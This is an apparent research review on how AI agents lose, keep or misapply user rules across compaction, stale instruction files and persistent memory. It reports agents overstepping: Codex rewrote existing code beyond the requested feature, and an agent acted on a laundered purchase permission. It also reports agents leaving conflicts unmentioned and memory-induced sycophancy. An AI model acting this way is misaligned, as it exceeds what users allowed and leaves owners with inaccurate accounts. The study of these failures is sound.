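Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious. In 84 tests with permitted actions, such as a purchase under the spending limit, agents completed 99% with a pinned rule and 90% with the rule in an ordinary, uncompacted conversation. However, pinning works only for a rule the software can identify and quote. Each of Chen's tasks had one clearly stated policy, but a real user may express a limit in half a sentence, or through several corrections without ever stating it as a rule.

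Other remedies address the loss less directly. Salle and colleagues had the software save the full conversation to disk and tell the agent where to find it. This didn't improve task scores, and they don't report whether it helped agents keep rules. An agent that no longer has a rule has little reason to search an old conversation for it. Compacting earlier makes each summary more likely to keep a rule, but it also produces more summaries, any of which could lose it.

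All of these remedies put the rule back into the context, where the model may still fail to follow it. In the inbox experiment, the deletion tool ran whenever the agent called it. If the software had required the user's confirmation for each deletion, the agent couldn't have deleted anything without approval, whatever the summary contained.

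## Instruction files that no longer match the code

Agent software that reloads an instruction file in every session also reloads its outdated lines. Suppose a team moves its status messages from `print` to the logging module but forgets to update the line "Use print() for progress messages". From then on, every agent on the project receives an instruction that conflicts with the code.

### How often files fall behind

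The highest published figure for neglected files comes from companies' private repositories. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 441 of these repositories, 217 of which had AI configuration files, and found that developers had committed 73.8% of those files once and never modified them. The files included tool settings and command templates as well as instructions. The history covered about 14 months, so some files had had little time to change.

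Owners of public projects seem to revise their files more often. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, cite the census *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* as finding that four in five sets of instructions changed after creation. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that four in ten files have only one modification event. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that 24 files, about a quarter of its sample, had a single commit, and that all 24 projects had kept changing their code.

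How often people edit a file doesn't reliably show whether its contents are still correct. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) therefore looked for outdated content directly. They ran DOCER, a checker designed for README files (projects' introductory pages), on the instruction files of 356 randomly chosen public repositories. DOCER extracts anything that looks like the name of a function, file or library, then searches for that name in the current code and in the code from when the instruction file first appeared. It counts a name as outdated if only the earlier code contains it.

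DOCER flagged at least one outdated name in 82 repositories (23.0%). Half of these repositories had only one, and flagged names made up 1.3% of the names the program could verify. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged names and judged 32 (64%) to be outdated. Many of the false alarms were ordinary English words. The program also misses names added to the file in a later edit. Because of both kinds of error, the true share of repositories could be lower or higher than 23.0%. Treude and Baltes treat the figure as a sign that the check is feasible, not as a precise rate.

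Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects and estimated that 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in README files from the same repositories. When a code change made a mention wrong, developers fixed it 61% of the time, usually in the same commit.

These checks catch an outdated instruction only when it mentions something that no longer exists. A line such as "store amounts of money as floating-point numbers" would pass in a project that has switched to whole cents, because it doesn't mention anything that has been removed. None of these studies measured how many files contain an outdated convention.

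### A test command that ran no tests

Some outdated lines cause an error as soon as the agent uses them. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three such lines from real, active projects: a test command, the location of a file, and a procedure for adding a component. Each had been correct until the code changed, and each stayed in its file through 2 to 13 later edits. They then had Claude Code, running Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, fix 22 small bugs with the line left outdated, corrected or removed, in 732 runs total.

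Agents used the stale test command in 78 of 80 runs and the stale procedure in 55 of 80. They never used the stale file location in 84 runs, because none of the bugs in those runs required the file.

The test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. Agents often passed its output through a second command to shorten it, and because that second command succeeded, the agent software reported no error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the repaired code ran no tests. Agents nearly always found the right folder within a few steps and fixed the bug. The stale command added about two tool calls per Sonnet run (7.8 against 5.8), though Mehtiyev and colleagues call this result exploratory.

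No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Agents used an outdated path in 133 runs, and the final reply mentioned the mismatch in only 21 of them, so most owners would not have learned of it and the next session would have had the same problem. Only correcting the test command saved Sonnet any work. When the command was deleted, Sonnet again needed 7.8 calls because it had to work out how to run the tests.

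### `print` in the file, logging in the code

An outdated convention in an instruction file produces no error, because code that prints messages runs as well as code that logs them. Xu and Wu wrote 40 small Python projects to study this case. Each had three to eight working modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature required four or five choices between two conventions, and each time the instruction file called for one while the existing code used the other. The request didn't mention conventions.

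There were 16 kinds of choice, and each occurred in both directions. For example, some files specified `print` in a project that used logging, and others did the reverse. A model's own preference for logging therefore couldn't bias the overall result towards the file or the code.

Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol attempted each project twice as it stood, and twice more after Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user-level file saying that the existing code takes precedence. This made 320 runs.

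| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex | Codex with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs whose final reply named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the instruction file. The share was 86.4% for Claude Code and 93.9% for Codex.

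Claude Code almost always noticed the conflict and mostly followed the file anyway. In one reply it listed four modules that "still use logging, pathlib, str.format() and absolute imports, which go against CLAUDE.md". The word "still" suggests the agent thought the code was out of date rather than the file.

Codex rarely mentioned the conflict, and in a quarter of its runs it changed the existing code to match the instruction file. In one of these runs, on a project named kanbanlite, `model.py` defined `Column` as an enumeration, a type that lists its permitted values, while `AGENTS.md` specified plain string constants. The user had asked only for a new feature, but Codex also replaced the enumeration with string constants. The project's original tests then failed because they could no longer import `Column`.

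The 20 rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from 9 existing files, and the original tests failed after 17 of them. Xu and Wu restored those tests after each run, so a failure means the agent broke something the tests relied on. The program might still have worked if the agent had updated everything else to match. But in a real project, other people's code may rely on the same names, and a reviewer expecting one feature would have to read changes to 9 files.

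### Why the file prevails

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the model receives the instruction file and the code. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as a command, even if its author only meant to describe what the code did. The model receives the line as an instruction and the code as tool output, so under the instruction hierarchy the outdated line takes priority over the code.

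If this account is right, agents should follow the file even when they have noticed the conflict, and an instruction that gives the code precedence should make them follow the code instead. Both predictions held. Claude Code's emphatic preamble can't be the main reason agents follow the file, because Codex has no such text and followed the file more often.

A model that follows the most explicit text, wherever it appears, would also follow the file and obey the added sentence. Xu and Wu always delivered that sentence as an instruction, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. A test that could would keep the wording the same but place it elsewhere, such as in an ordinary document that the agent finds.

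An earlier experiment came closer to that test. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) put ten engineering rules in a file called `STYLE.md` and set up the existing code to break either four or all ten of them. In all 39 trials, agents followed the written rule every time it conflicted with the code. The trials covered three models in one agent program, plus a second agent program. Agents followed the file even in trials where it called for the worse practice, such as dividing money as floating-point numbers, so good judgement about code can't explain the result.

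Agent software doesn't normally load a file named `STYLE.md`, so the agents probably had to open it themselves. If so, the rules and the code both arrived as tool output, and the agents still followed the rules over the code every time. The tasks apparently included an instruction to reread the document, which may have given it some of the user's authority. Still, this result weakens the claim that the channel determines whether agents follow the rules or the code. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the cause is authority, the form of the text or the order of reading.

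Rank also can't explain why compliance varied with the subject of the rule. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration, even though it received those rules in the same way as the others. The experiment shows that agents usually follow a written convention over contrary code, and that a further instruction can change this. It doesn't show which feature of the written convention makes agents follow it.

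### One sentence that reverses the outcome

The added sentence tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code conflict, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. With it, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. No agent rewrote existing code, and all runs passed the tests.

Unlike a checker, the sentence works before anyone has found the outdated line. It also prompts Codex to report conflicts it otherwise leaves out, so the owner can correct the file.

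Deleting a suspect file is a weaker remedy than correcting it. Mohammadi and colleagues tested agents on code that always showed the better practice. The agents chose that practice in 100% of their decisions when they had a correct standard, 33% when they had no standard, and 0% when the standard called for the worse practice. Good examples in the code were a poor substitute for a correct written rule.

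### When the file is right and the code is old

Xu and Wu treat the file as the outdated side in all 40 projects. The agents weren't told which side was outdated. They saw a file and some code that didn't match, which also happens during a planned migration. A team that decides to move from `print` to logging may write the new rule first and then spend months changing the code, so the file is right even though most of the code doesn't follow it yet.

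Some of the test projects looked like this, with a file that called for logging and code that printed. Xu and Wu don't report the two directions separately, but agents with the sentence matched the code in nine out of ten choices overall. A team halfway through such a migration should therefore expect the sentence to make its agents write more `print` calls. Without the sentence, agents would mostly follow the file, as they did when Mohammadi and colleagues paired a sound standard with poor code, and this would advance the migration.

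Rules that are ahead of the code are common in at least one category, dependency rules, which limit the parts or libraries that a part of a program may use. Ghimire and Damian write that such rules often describe "the architecture a team wants, not the one it has". The code already broke 33 of the 184 rules they examined (18%) on the day the rules were written. The violations were usually in older code, and nearly all of those 33 rules stayed broken.

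The sentence wouldn't override all 33, because it refers to conventions in the existing code, and one forgotten import in a large project isn't a convention. A new rule is most at risk at the start of a migration, when nearly every module still does things the old way.

A user-level sentence also applies to every project its owner opens, whatever the project's stage. Xu and Wu suggest that makers of agent software put the same rule in the system prompt. Users would then not have to add it themselves, but it would also work against every team with an unfinished migration, including teams that don't know the rule exists.

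A team can state in its instruction file how the code is changing. Ghimire and Damian give an invented example, "Do not import 'moment'; we are replacing it". From this, an agent can tell that existing imports of `moment` are leftovers. They report that 74% of the directives in the census come without a reason, so an agent usually can't tell from the text whether a rule describes a change the team plans to make or a practice it has since abandoned.

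An agent might be able to use the project's history to choose between the file and the code. A line older than the convention in the code is probably out of date, while a newer one probably records a decision. None of these experiments tested having the agent check the dates. A more cautious remedy would keep only the second half of the sentence, so that the agent reports each conflict and the owner decides. Xu and Wu tested both halves together, so the effect of the reporting half alone is unknown. That half would probably change little about what Claude Code writes, since Claude Code already reported the conflicts and followed the file.

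### Rules that past practice can't refute

Xu and Wu separate lines that describe the code from rules for the agent. "We use print for progress messages" is a description, which anyone can check against the code. "Run the tests before you commit" is a command. If the last ten commits went in without tests, people or agents failed to follow the command, but that doesn't make it false.

The same mismatch between a line and a repository can therefore call for opposite responses.

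| Line in the file | What the repository contains | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| "Run the tests with `pytest tests/ifds`" | The folder has moved | Use the new folder and report the old line |
| "Use print() for progress messages" | Every module uses logging | Find out whether the line is a relic or a plan |
| "Do not import 'moment'; we are replacing it" | Many modules import it | Follow the line |
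| "Never push to main" | A long history of pushes to main | Follow the line |

"Never push to main" limits what the agent may do, while the commit history mostly records what the project's maintainers did. They may have had permission to push, and their mistakes may be the reason for the rule. The consultant's sent mail likewise contains hundreds of messages that she wrote herself and sent without anyone's approval. An agent that inferred its permissions from that folder would conclude that it could email clients without asking.

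Xu and Wu's sentence, read literally, doesn't affect such rules, because it covers conventions in existing code and not actions. But if an instruction file says "Never read the credentials file" and an old script in the project reads that file, an agent could treat the script as an existing convention and the prohibition as outdated documentation. The results can't show whether the sentence weakens prohibitions or approval rules, because all 16 kinds of choice in the experiment concerned how to write code. A user who adopts the sentence could restrict it to descriptions and coding style and add that limits on the agent's actions stay in force, though that wording is also untested.

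A program can test every import against a dependency rule, as Ghimire and Damian's did, but a failed test still doesn't show whether the rule or the code needs to change. New violations were rare in the 7,480 later commits they compared. Commits with traces of an agent broke a rule in 0.29% of cases and other commits in 0.16%, but this difference is based on only 14 violations and could be due to chance.

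Prohibitions can go stale too, but usually for reasons that the code doesn't record. "Don't touch the payments module until the audit is over" expires when the audit ends, and the agent may have no way of knowing that. Sometimes what a command refers to disappears. Xu and Wu found that, for 24 days, an `AGENTS.md` file in Codex's own repository told agents to update a document that its maintainers had already deleted. An agent can discover that a document is missing, but it has to ask whether the audit is over unless the owner wrote an end date into the rule.

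## Remembered preferences that have expired or do not apply

Memory entries about a person also go out of date, and an agent usually has no code to check them against. Someone who told an assistant that she cycles to work may never mention that she has stopped. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect such changes from indirect evidence.

In their main example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks for help with a leg broken at basketball. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that understood it would stop recommending bike routes. Chao and colleagues call this an *implicit conflict* and define it by two conditions. First, an earlier message supports a belief v about some attribute a of the user, such as how she commutes, and a new message m rules that belief out, given general knowledge K:

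m ⊨_K ¬v(a)

Second, the user never withdraws the belief outright. "I no longer cycle" would make the conflict explicit and take it out of the benchmark.

Some conflicts concern a single attribute, such as where a user lives. For example, a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In other conflicts, a change in one part of a user's life makes a belief about another outdated, as the broken leg does for the commute.

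The benchmark has 400 scenarios, which a model generated and human experts reviewed. The two remarks sit in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens, mostly about other things. For each scenario, Chao and colleagues put three separate questions to the model:

- A direct question: does the user still commute by bike?
- A request with a false premise: since the user rides every day, draw up a maintenance plan for the bike.
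- An ordinary request that mentions neither remark: suggest a commute plan for this week.

Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of correct answers for conflicts within one attribute, then the share for knock-on effects. The first four rows are models that received the conversation itself. The other rows are memory systems, all running on GPT-4o mini, and CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype.

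| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0% / 9.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 11.0% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
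| Mem0 | 17.0% / 3.5% | 1.0% / 0.0% | 22.0% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Zep | 10.0% / 3.0% | 0.0% / 1.0% | 19.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% |
| CUPMem | 91.0% / 89.0% | 78.0% / 75.0% | 32.0% / 43.0% | 68.0% |

The newest of these models came out in March 2026, so current ones may do better. The false-premise column also overstates the problem. A user who says she rides every day is in a position to know, and her statement is more recent than the injury, so a model can reasonably accept it. The gap between the direct question and the ordinary request is harder to justify. Qwen3.5-27B could usually identify a belief as out of date when asked, but it still planned around that belief when given an ordinary request.

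Most memory systems did no better than GPT-4o mini without a memory system. Chao and colleagues traced the problem in LightMem, the best existing system, to the step where it stored the new remark. LightMem found the matching old entry 60.5% of the time but marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update, so both versions stayed in memory. Its search returned the new remark in 77.5% of the cases with a direct question or a false premise, so the evidence was usually available.

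CUPMem makes that decision when new information arrives. For every old entry that might be affected, including entries about other parts of the user's life, a model decides whether to keep it, replace it, mark it stale or mark the matter as unknown. Answers may rely only on entries still marked active. This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but most of the gain came from direct questions and false premises. On ordinary requests, which are closest to what an agent receives, CUPMem still failed more than half the time.

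### Preferences revised over weeks and months

Changes that the user states outright are easier to handle, at least when they come one at a time. *TEPA* (2026) includes a test with 300 questions in which a later fact directly replaces an earlier one. Keeping only the newest value for each item in memory produced 89.0% correct answers, compared with 58.3% when everything was kept.

Changes accumulate over longer periods. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) simulated ten people talking to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter. The quarter-long simulations averaged 1,991 sessions per person, or about 22 a day, with 1,171 changes to what the assistant should remember. Updates and deletions made up 37% of those changes.

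Ordinary scoring checks only whether an answer contains the right information, so an answer that recommends both a current favourite and an abandoned one gets full marks. Uddin and colleagues therefore subtract something for outdated content:

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA)),  where λ = N_forget / (N_presence + N_forget)

FAMA stands for forgetting-aware memory accuracy. MPA is the share of required items that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated items that it leaves out. N_presence and N_forget are the numbers of required and outdated items. If a question has three required items and one outdated item, λ is 1/4, and an answer that includes all four items scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

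All six memory systems scored lower on recommendations, where preferences matter most, when the conversations covered a quarter rather than a week. MemoBase had the highest weekly score, 68.9 out of 100, and fell to 45.6. Across all tasks, the average deduction for outdated content rose from 18.2 to 29.5 points out of a possible 300. For models that read the conversations directly, without extended reasoning, the deduction fell from 32.6 to 17.8, but the longer histories no longer fitted into the context, so these models lost current preferences along with old ones.

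The researchers also read 25 wrong recommendations from the best memory system and blamed 16 on outdated preferences. In one case, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system recommended a historical biography. All six systems used GPT-4o mini to write their answers, so a stronger model might have used the same entries better.

FAMA would be a poor score for standing constraints because it can give similar scores to errors that harm the user to very different degrees. If the items in the example above were rules, an agent that kept a withdrawn rule alongside the three current ones would score 0.75, and an agent that lost one current rule would score 0.67.

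### True memories in the wrong place

A memory can be accurate and up to date and still not belong in an answer. Pulipaka and colleagues built *PersistBench* to measure two such failures. In *cross-domain leakage*, a memory from one part of the user's life influences an answer about another part, where it is irrelevant. In *memory-induced sycophancy*, a stored belief or trait leads the model to side with the user on a question that calls for a neutral answer.

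In one leakage example, a user asks where a society should draw the line between compassion for people in crisis and encouraging dependency. The memory includes an entry about lending rent money to a brother who left an office job to become a musician. Models mentioned the brother in their answers to this philosophical question. In a sycophancy example, the memory describes a lead software engineer who considers daily stand-up meetings a form of micromanagement. When asked what a proposal for a team's daily workflow should include, models endorsed that opinion and left out the case for meetings.

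The benchmark has 200 tests for each failure and 100 control tests in which a good answer needs the memory. Without the controls, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring everything it remembered.

| Failure | Median of 18 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain leakage | 53% | 4.0% (GPT-5.2) | 91.0% (Qwen3-235B Thinking) |
| Memory-induced sycophancy | 97.8% | 59.0% (GPT-5.2) | 100% (three models) |
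| Missing or incomplete use of a relevant memory | 16.5% | 2.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 59.0% (Llama 4 Maverick) |

These rates don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for memories and questions that made models fail, and kept only cases that also made other models fail. For leakage and sycophancy, they gave each model three attempts and counted a failure if any of them was bad. When they swapped in memories from unrelated tests, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the original memories cause most of it.

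Some of the sycophancy cases are also debatable, since an engineer who dislikes stand-ups may well want a proposal without them. Standing constraints are meant to make the agent defer to the user, so an agent told to ask before emailing clients should do so whether or not it thinks the rule is sensible. Leakage is the more relevant failure here, because a rule can spread beyond the work it was meant for, as the story about the brother did.

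*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests remembered preferences about how an agent should assist its user, which are closer to standing constraints. Keeping memory in files helped agents choose the right preference and follow changes to it, but didn't stop them from applying preferences in the wrong contexts. Systems that searched their memory did no better than an agent with no memory, and sometimes failed to retrieve a stored preference when making a decision. The study covered only four users.

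Showing the model fewer memories can reduce leakage, but it can also leave out memories the model needs. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only memories whose text was similar enough to the request. At the strictest setting, leakage fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a relevant memory rose from 20% to 97%. When a second model chose the memories instead, those failures rose only from 19% to 27%, but leakage fell only to 31% and sycophancy hardly changed. Either filter could drop the consultant's approval rule, as any search of memory can.

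### "Ask before emailing clients" after a change of job

Suppose the consultant saved "ask before emailing clients" while she worked for a firm where a partner had to see every letter. She has since moved to another firm, or has stayed and handed the correspondence to a colleague. STALE, PersistBench and *From Recall to Forgetting* score what a model writes in reply and don't let it send anything, so what follows is based on reasoning rather than test results.

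| Error | If she has changed jobs | If a colleague has taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a rule that has lapsed | The agent holds up every email for an approval the new firm doesn't require | The agent asks her and not the colleague, and the report waits for someone who no longer follows the account |
| Dropping a rule that still holds | A new client receives an email she would have stopped | A client receives an email that neither of them has read |
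| Extending the rule or an approval too far | The agent also asks before writing to colleagues and suppliers | The agent takes the colleague's approval for one account as approval for all of them |

Most of these errors cost time, but a few put an unwanted email in front of a client. Let p be the probability that she still wants the rule, q the cost of an unnecessary question, and s the average cost of sending an email without an approval she still wanted. Asking is cheaper than sending when

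p·s > (1 − p)·q,  which is the same as  p > q / (q + s)

If sending an unapproved email is a hundred times as bad as asking a needless question, the agent should ask whenever there is more than about a 1% chance that the rule requiring approval still applies. So it should keep asking even when the rule has probably lapsed.

That calculation covers a single email, but the needless questions add up over a few hundred. Waiting can also do harm, for instance when a client must be told tonight that a contract contains a wrong figure. It would be better for the agent to ask once about the rule: "You saved this at your old firm. Does it still apply?" Her answer settles what to do in every later case, including whose approval to get now.

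This also limits what STALE can show about standing constraints. Its scoring rewards a system for concluding that an old belief no longer holds, even though the user never withdrew it. That is right for facts about the world, such as the user's commute. But a standing constraint holds until its owner withdraws it, and a new job is only a reason to ask whether she has. A memory system that did well on STALE by discarding old entries on its own judgement might discard her approval rule when she mentioned her new office.

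Exceptions call for the opposite treatment. If she once said that Hartmann's weekly report could go out without her approval, the agent should be quick to doubt that permission after a change of job. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that such permissions can outlast the user's consent without any part of the system detecting it.

### Permissions that memory keeps or invents

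Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested how a model acts on remembered permissions when nobody is trying to deceive it. One model read an organization's history session by session and kept a memory of who was allowed to do what. A second model saw only that memory and had to decide whether to carry out a purchase, a change to a computer system or a financial trade.

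In one case, an approver allowed a buyer to spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrowed the permission to lunches only. Later, an accounting record with no authority over permissions listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". One model copied that category into memory as part of the permission, and another model ordered $6,000 of refreshments.

The table gives averages over the three fields of work, seven models that wrote memories, and two models that acted on them. All rows except the second use structured records.

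| How the model kept the memory | Forbidden requests the agent carried out | Permitted requests the agent carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Updated it each session, as free text | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Updated it each session | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Updated it, with an instruction to record only what an approver granted | 13.5% | 92.2% |
| Updated it and rebuilt it from the full history every three sessions | 4.3% | 96.0% |

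When the memory wrongly showed a permission, the second model acted on it in 99.0% of trials. With a corrected memory, it did so in 1 of 390. The comparison shows that the memory caused these violations, but the researchers had chosen acting models that made no mistakes with a correct memory, so other models might do worse.

Repeating a superseded permission can bring it back into memory. In a controlled test, memories contained a false permission in 0.5% of cases when nobody mentioned the superseded permission again, and in 17.5% when two later messages restated it. The consultant's old emails could bring back the Hartmann exception in the same way. The test cases are synthetic and concern permissions in organizations, so the percentages may not carry over to one person's rule about email.

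The remedies had drawbacks. Rebuilding used up to three times as much input, and its benefit depended on timing. In one small test, agents carried out 2.5% of forbidden requests when the rebuild came after the misleading messages and 48.1% when two more updates followed the rebuild. The instruction to record only permissions granted by approvers helped in purchasing and finance but nearly doubled violations in cybersecurity, from 10.5% to 20.4%, because more of the model's updates failed and left old permissions in place. A filter that deleted any record citing someone without authority reduced violations from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also reduced the share of permitted requests that agents carried out from 93.1% to 53.2%.

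### Expiry, scope and checks before use

GitHub's Copilot Memory, a product already in use, combines several remedies. At launch, it deleted entries after a fixed 28 days (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's current documentation, it now deletes an entry only after 28 days without use, and the count may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses the entry.

If limits on an agent expire when they go unused, some may expire too early and others may last too long. A rule about a rare event, such as "never delete the production database", could expire before the one session that needs it. A rule that the agent wrongly applies every day may never expire, because each use renews it. An expiry date that the user sets, such as the end of a contract, would avoid both problems.

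The software that reads the memory also has to check for expiry marks. *StaleBench* (2026) reports that Graphiti, a memory system, marks facts as invalid when newer ones replace them, but that its default search ignores the mark.

Copilot also records where each memory applies. A fact about a repository is used only in that repository, while a personal preference applies wherever the user works. Personal preferences include communication style, choice of tools and conventions for git, the program that tracks changes to code, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026). If a programmer's rule for her employer's project, "never push to main", is saved as a personal preference, it will also apply to a hobby project where she works alone and pushing to main is harmless.

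On business plans, Copilot also ties each preference to the organization that pays for the user's licence, and retrieves only those tied to the organization paying at the time. If the consultant changed employers, Copilot would stop retrieving her old firm's approval rule. But it would also stop retrieving any limit she meant to keep for herself, and she might not notice until the agent had acted.

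Asking the user is the least developed of these remedies. GitHub (2026) announced in May that when Copilot wants to save an entry, its permission prompt now states whether the entry will be a personal preference or a repository fact visible to all contributors. The user can then catch a wrong scope before the entry is saved. She can also review and delete entries later, but she has to think to do it. None of the three conversation benchmarks tested an agent that asks its user to confirm an old memory.

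The agent checks a stored fact by following its citations and reading those lines in the current version of the code. GitHub (2026) tested this by planting false memories whose citations pointed to irrelevant or missing code. It reports that agents consistently found the contradictions and stored corrected versions, but doesn't say how many cases it tried. In a separate trial, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memories and 83% when it didn't. This difference shows that the memories were useful, but not how much the checking contributed.

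Preferences don't get the same check. Copilot may store the user's own words as the source, but its documentation says only that it "uses its best judgment to confirm the preference still applies". STALE tested that kind of judgement, and most models did badly. An agent can still use the quotation to see what the rule covered, but not whether the user still wants it. If the consultant originally said "ask me before you email any of the firm's clients", the agent can see that the rule concerned one firm's clients and not her suppliers.

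A user can make an entry easier to judge later by stating when it applies and what the agent should do when it no longer does: "While I work at this firm, ask me before emailing its clients. If I change jobs or hand over the correspondence, ask me whether this still applies." No study has measured whether agents follow such a clause.

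## Whether a correction carries over to new situations

Users often state a limit for the first time when they complain that the agent has crossed it. Suppose the consultant never wrote her line about clients, and the agent emails a draft report to a client called Acme. "You should not have emailed Acme without asking," she tells it. To do better in later sessions, the agent has to save a rule, and her sentence fits at least three:

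- Ask before contacting Acme.
- Ask before emailing a client.
- Ask before sending any message.

The table shows what each rule requires in four new cases.

| Next action | Rule about Acme | Rule about emailing clients | Rule about all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email Acme a second report | ask | ask | ask |
| Email a report to Hartmann, another client | send | ask | ask |
| Send Acme a chat message | ask | send | ask |
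| Email receipts to her bookkeeper | send | send | ask |

Any of the three would have stopped the email she complained about, so the complaint can't decide between them. In terms of probability:

P(rule | complaint) ∝ P(complaint | rule) × P(rule)

Here P(rule) is how likely the rule seemed beforehand, and P(complaint | rule) is how likely she would be to make this complaint if she had that rule in mind. If she would have said much the same under all three rules, the complaint leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, and the agent's choice depends on what it already assumed about users. Her mention of Acme favours the narrow rule, but only slightly, because people usually name the case they are dealing with even when they have a broader rule in mind.

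Later events can narrow the choice. The rule about Acme is too narrow if she also complains about an email to Hartmann, and the rule about all messages is too broad if she says the agent needn't ask about the bookkeeper. Her silence is weak evidence, because an agent that always asks gives her nothing to complain about, and one that sends without asking may have sent something she hasn't noticed.

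Knowing her reason would help more. Perhaps the report contained prices she hadn't approved. The agent could then send Acme a meeting time without asking, but it shouldn't post the prices on her website, even though none of the three rules covers that. Or perhaps she is in a dispute with Acme, in which case the limit should end when the dispute does.

The agent could ask whether she means only Acme or every client. Until she answers, one of the broader rules is safer, since a needless question does less harm than another unapproved email.

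### Recurrence, transfer and restraint

An agent can learn from a correction in one respect and fail in another. Assume that the consultant meant all clients. Three tests then check different things:

- *Recurrence*: the same situation comes up again. The agent is about to email Acme and should ask.
- *Transfer*: a new situation comes up to which the same reason applies. The agent is about to email Hartmann and should ask.
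- *Restraint*: a situation comes up to which the rule doesn't extend. The agent is about to email the bookkeeper and should send.

An agent that saves nothing passes the restraint test but fails the recurrence and transfer tests, while an agent that asks before every message does the reverse. A score on one test is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent learned the right rule. The chat assistants that mentioned a brother's rent when answering a question about society failed at restraint, although their memory was accurate.

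### How products turn a complaint into stored text

Claude Code would probably save the consultant's complaint as what Anthropic calls a "feedback" note. These notes can also record approaches that she confirms, which helps set a rule's limits. For example, if she says "yes, just send those receipts," that rules out the broadest reading of her complaint.

A programmer's blog post, *current state of my claude code memory files* (2026), describes feedback notes as having three parts: a rule, a "Why" and a "How to apply". The last two have room for the rule's reason and scope. But if the consultant gave no reason, the agent has to guess one or leave the "Why" empty. In a later session, the model may mistake a guess for something she said.

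The later session may not include the reason, because only the memory index loads at the start. When the index nears its size limit, the software reminds the agent to keep one line per entry and move details to separate files. If the line is "ask before emailing Acme", an agent about to email Hartmann has little reason to open the file containing the reason for that rule.

Other products handle the complaint differently. The table combines their makers' descriptions with the details of Claude Code.

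| Product | Who writes the entry | How the user can review it | When the agent can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | the agent, during the session | she can open, edit or delete the text files | index at the start of each session in the project, details on demand |
| Codex, if she has turned memories on | a background process, after the conversation has been idle | the entries are local files | in later sessions |
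| Cursor, as described in August 2025 | a second model, during the conversation | uncertain, since users got conflicting answers about the feature | uncertain for the same reason |
| GitHub Copilot | the agent, while it works | a permission prompt states the scope before saving, and she can delete entries later | in the same repository, or across her work if it is a personal preference |

Copilot's prompt wouldn't settle whether the Acme rule applies only to Acme or to all clients. It distinguishes personal preferences from facts about a repository, and both versions of the rule are personal preferences. Claude Code may show her a message such as "Saved 2 memories", but she has to open the files to find out which rule the agent chose.

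### Learning from edits to a draft

An earlier line of research used corrections that people make without explaining anything. When a user turns an agent's paragraph into bullet points, the edit reveals a preference. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a framework called PRELUDE around such edits. In round t, the agent writes a draft y_t, the user changes it to y′_t, and the cost is the amount of editing:

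c_t = Δ_edit(y_t, y′_t)

Δ_edit is the smallest number of tokens the user would have to insert, delete or replace. The agent tries to minimize the total over all rounds.

The researchers' method, CIPHER, stores a description of the preference behind each edit:

1. The agent receives a document and searches its history for the most similar earlier documents, either one or five.
2. A language model merges the preferences stored with them into one description, which the agent uses to write its draft.
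3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edit exceeds a set size, the model describes the preference that best explains it, and the agent stores that description with the document. Otherwise the agent stores the description it has just used.

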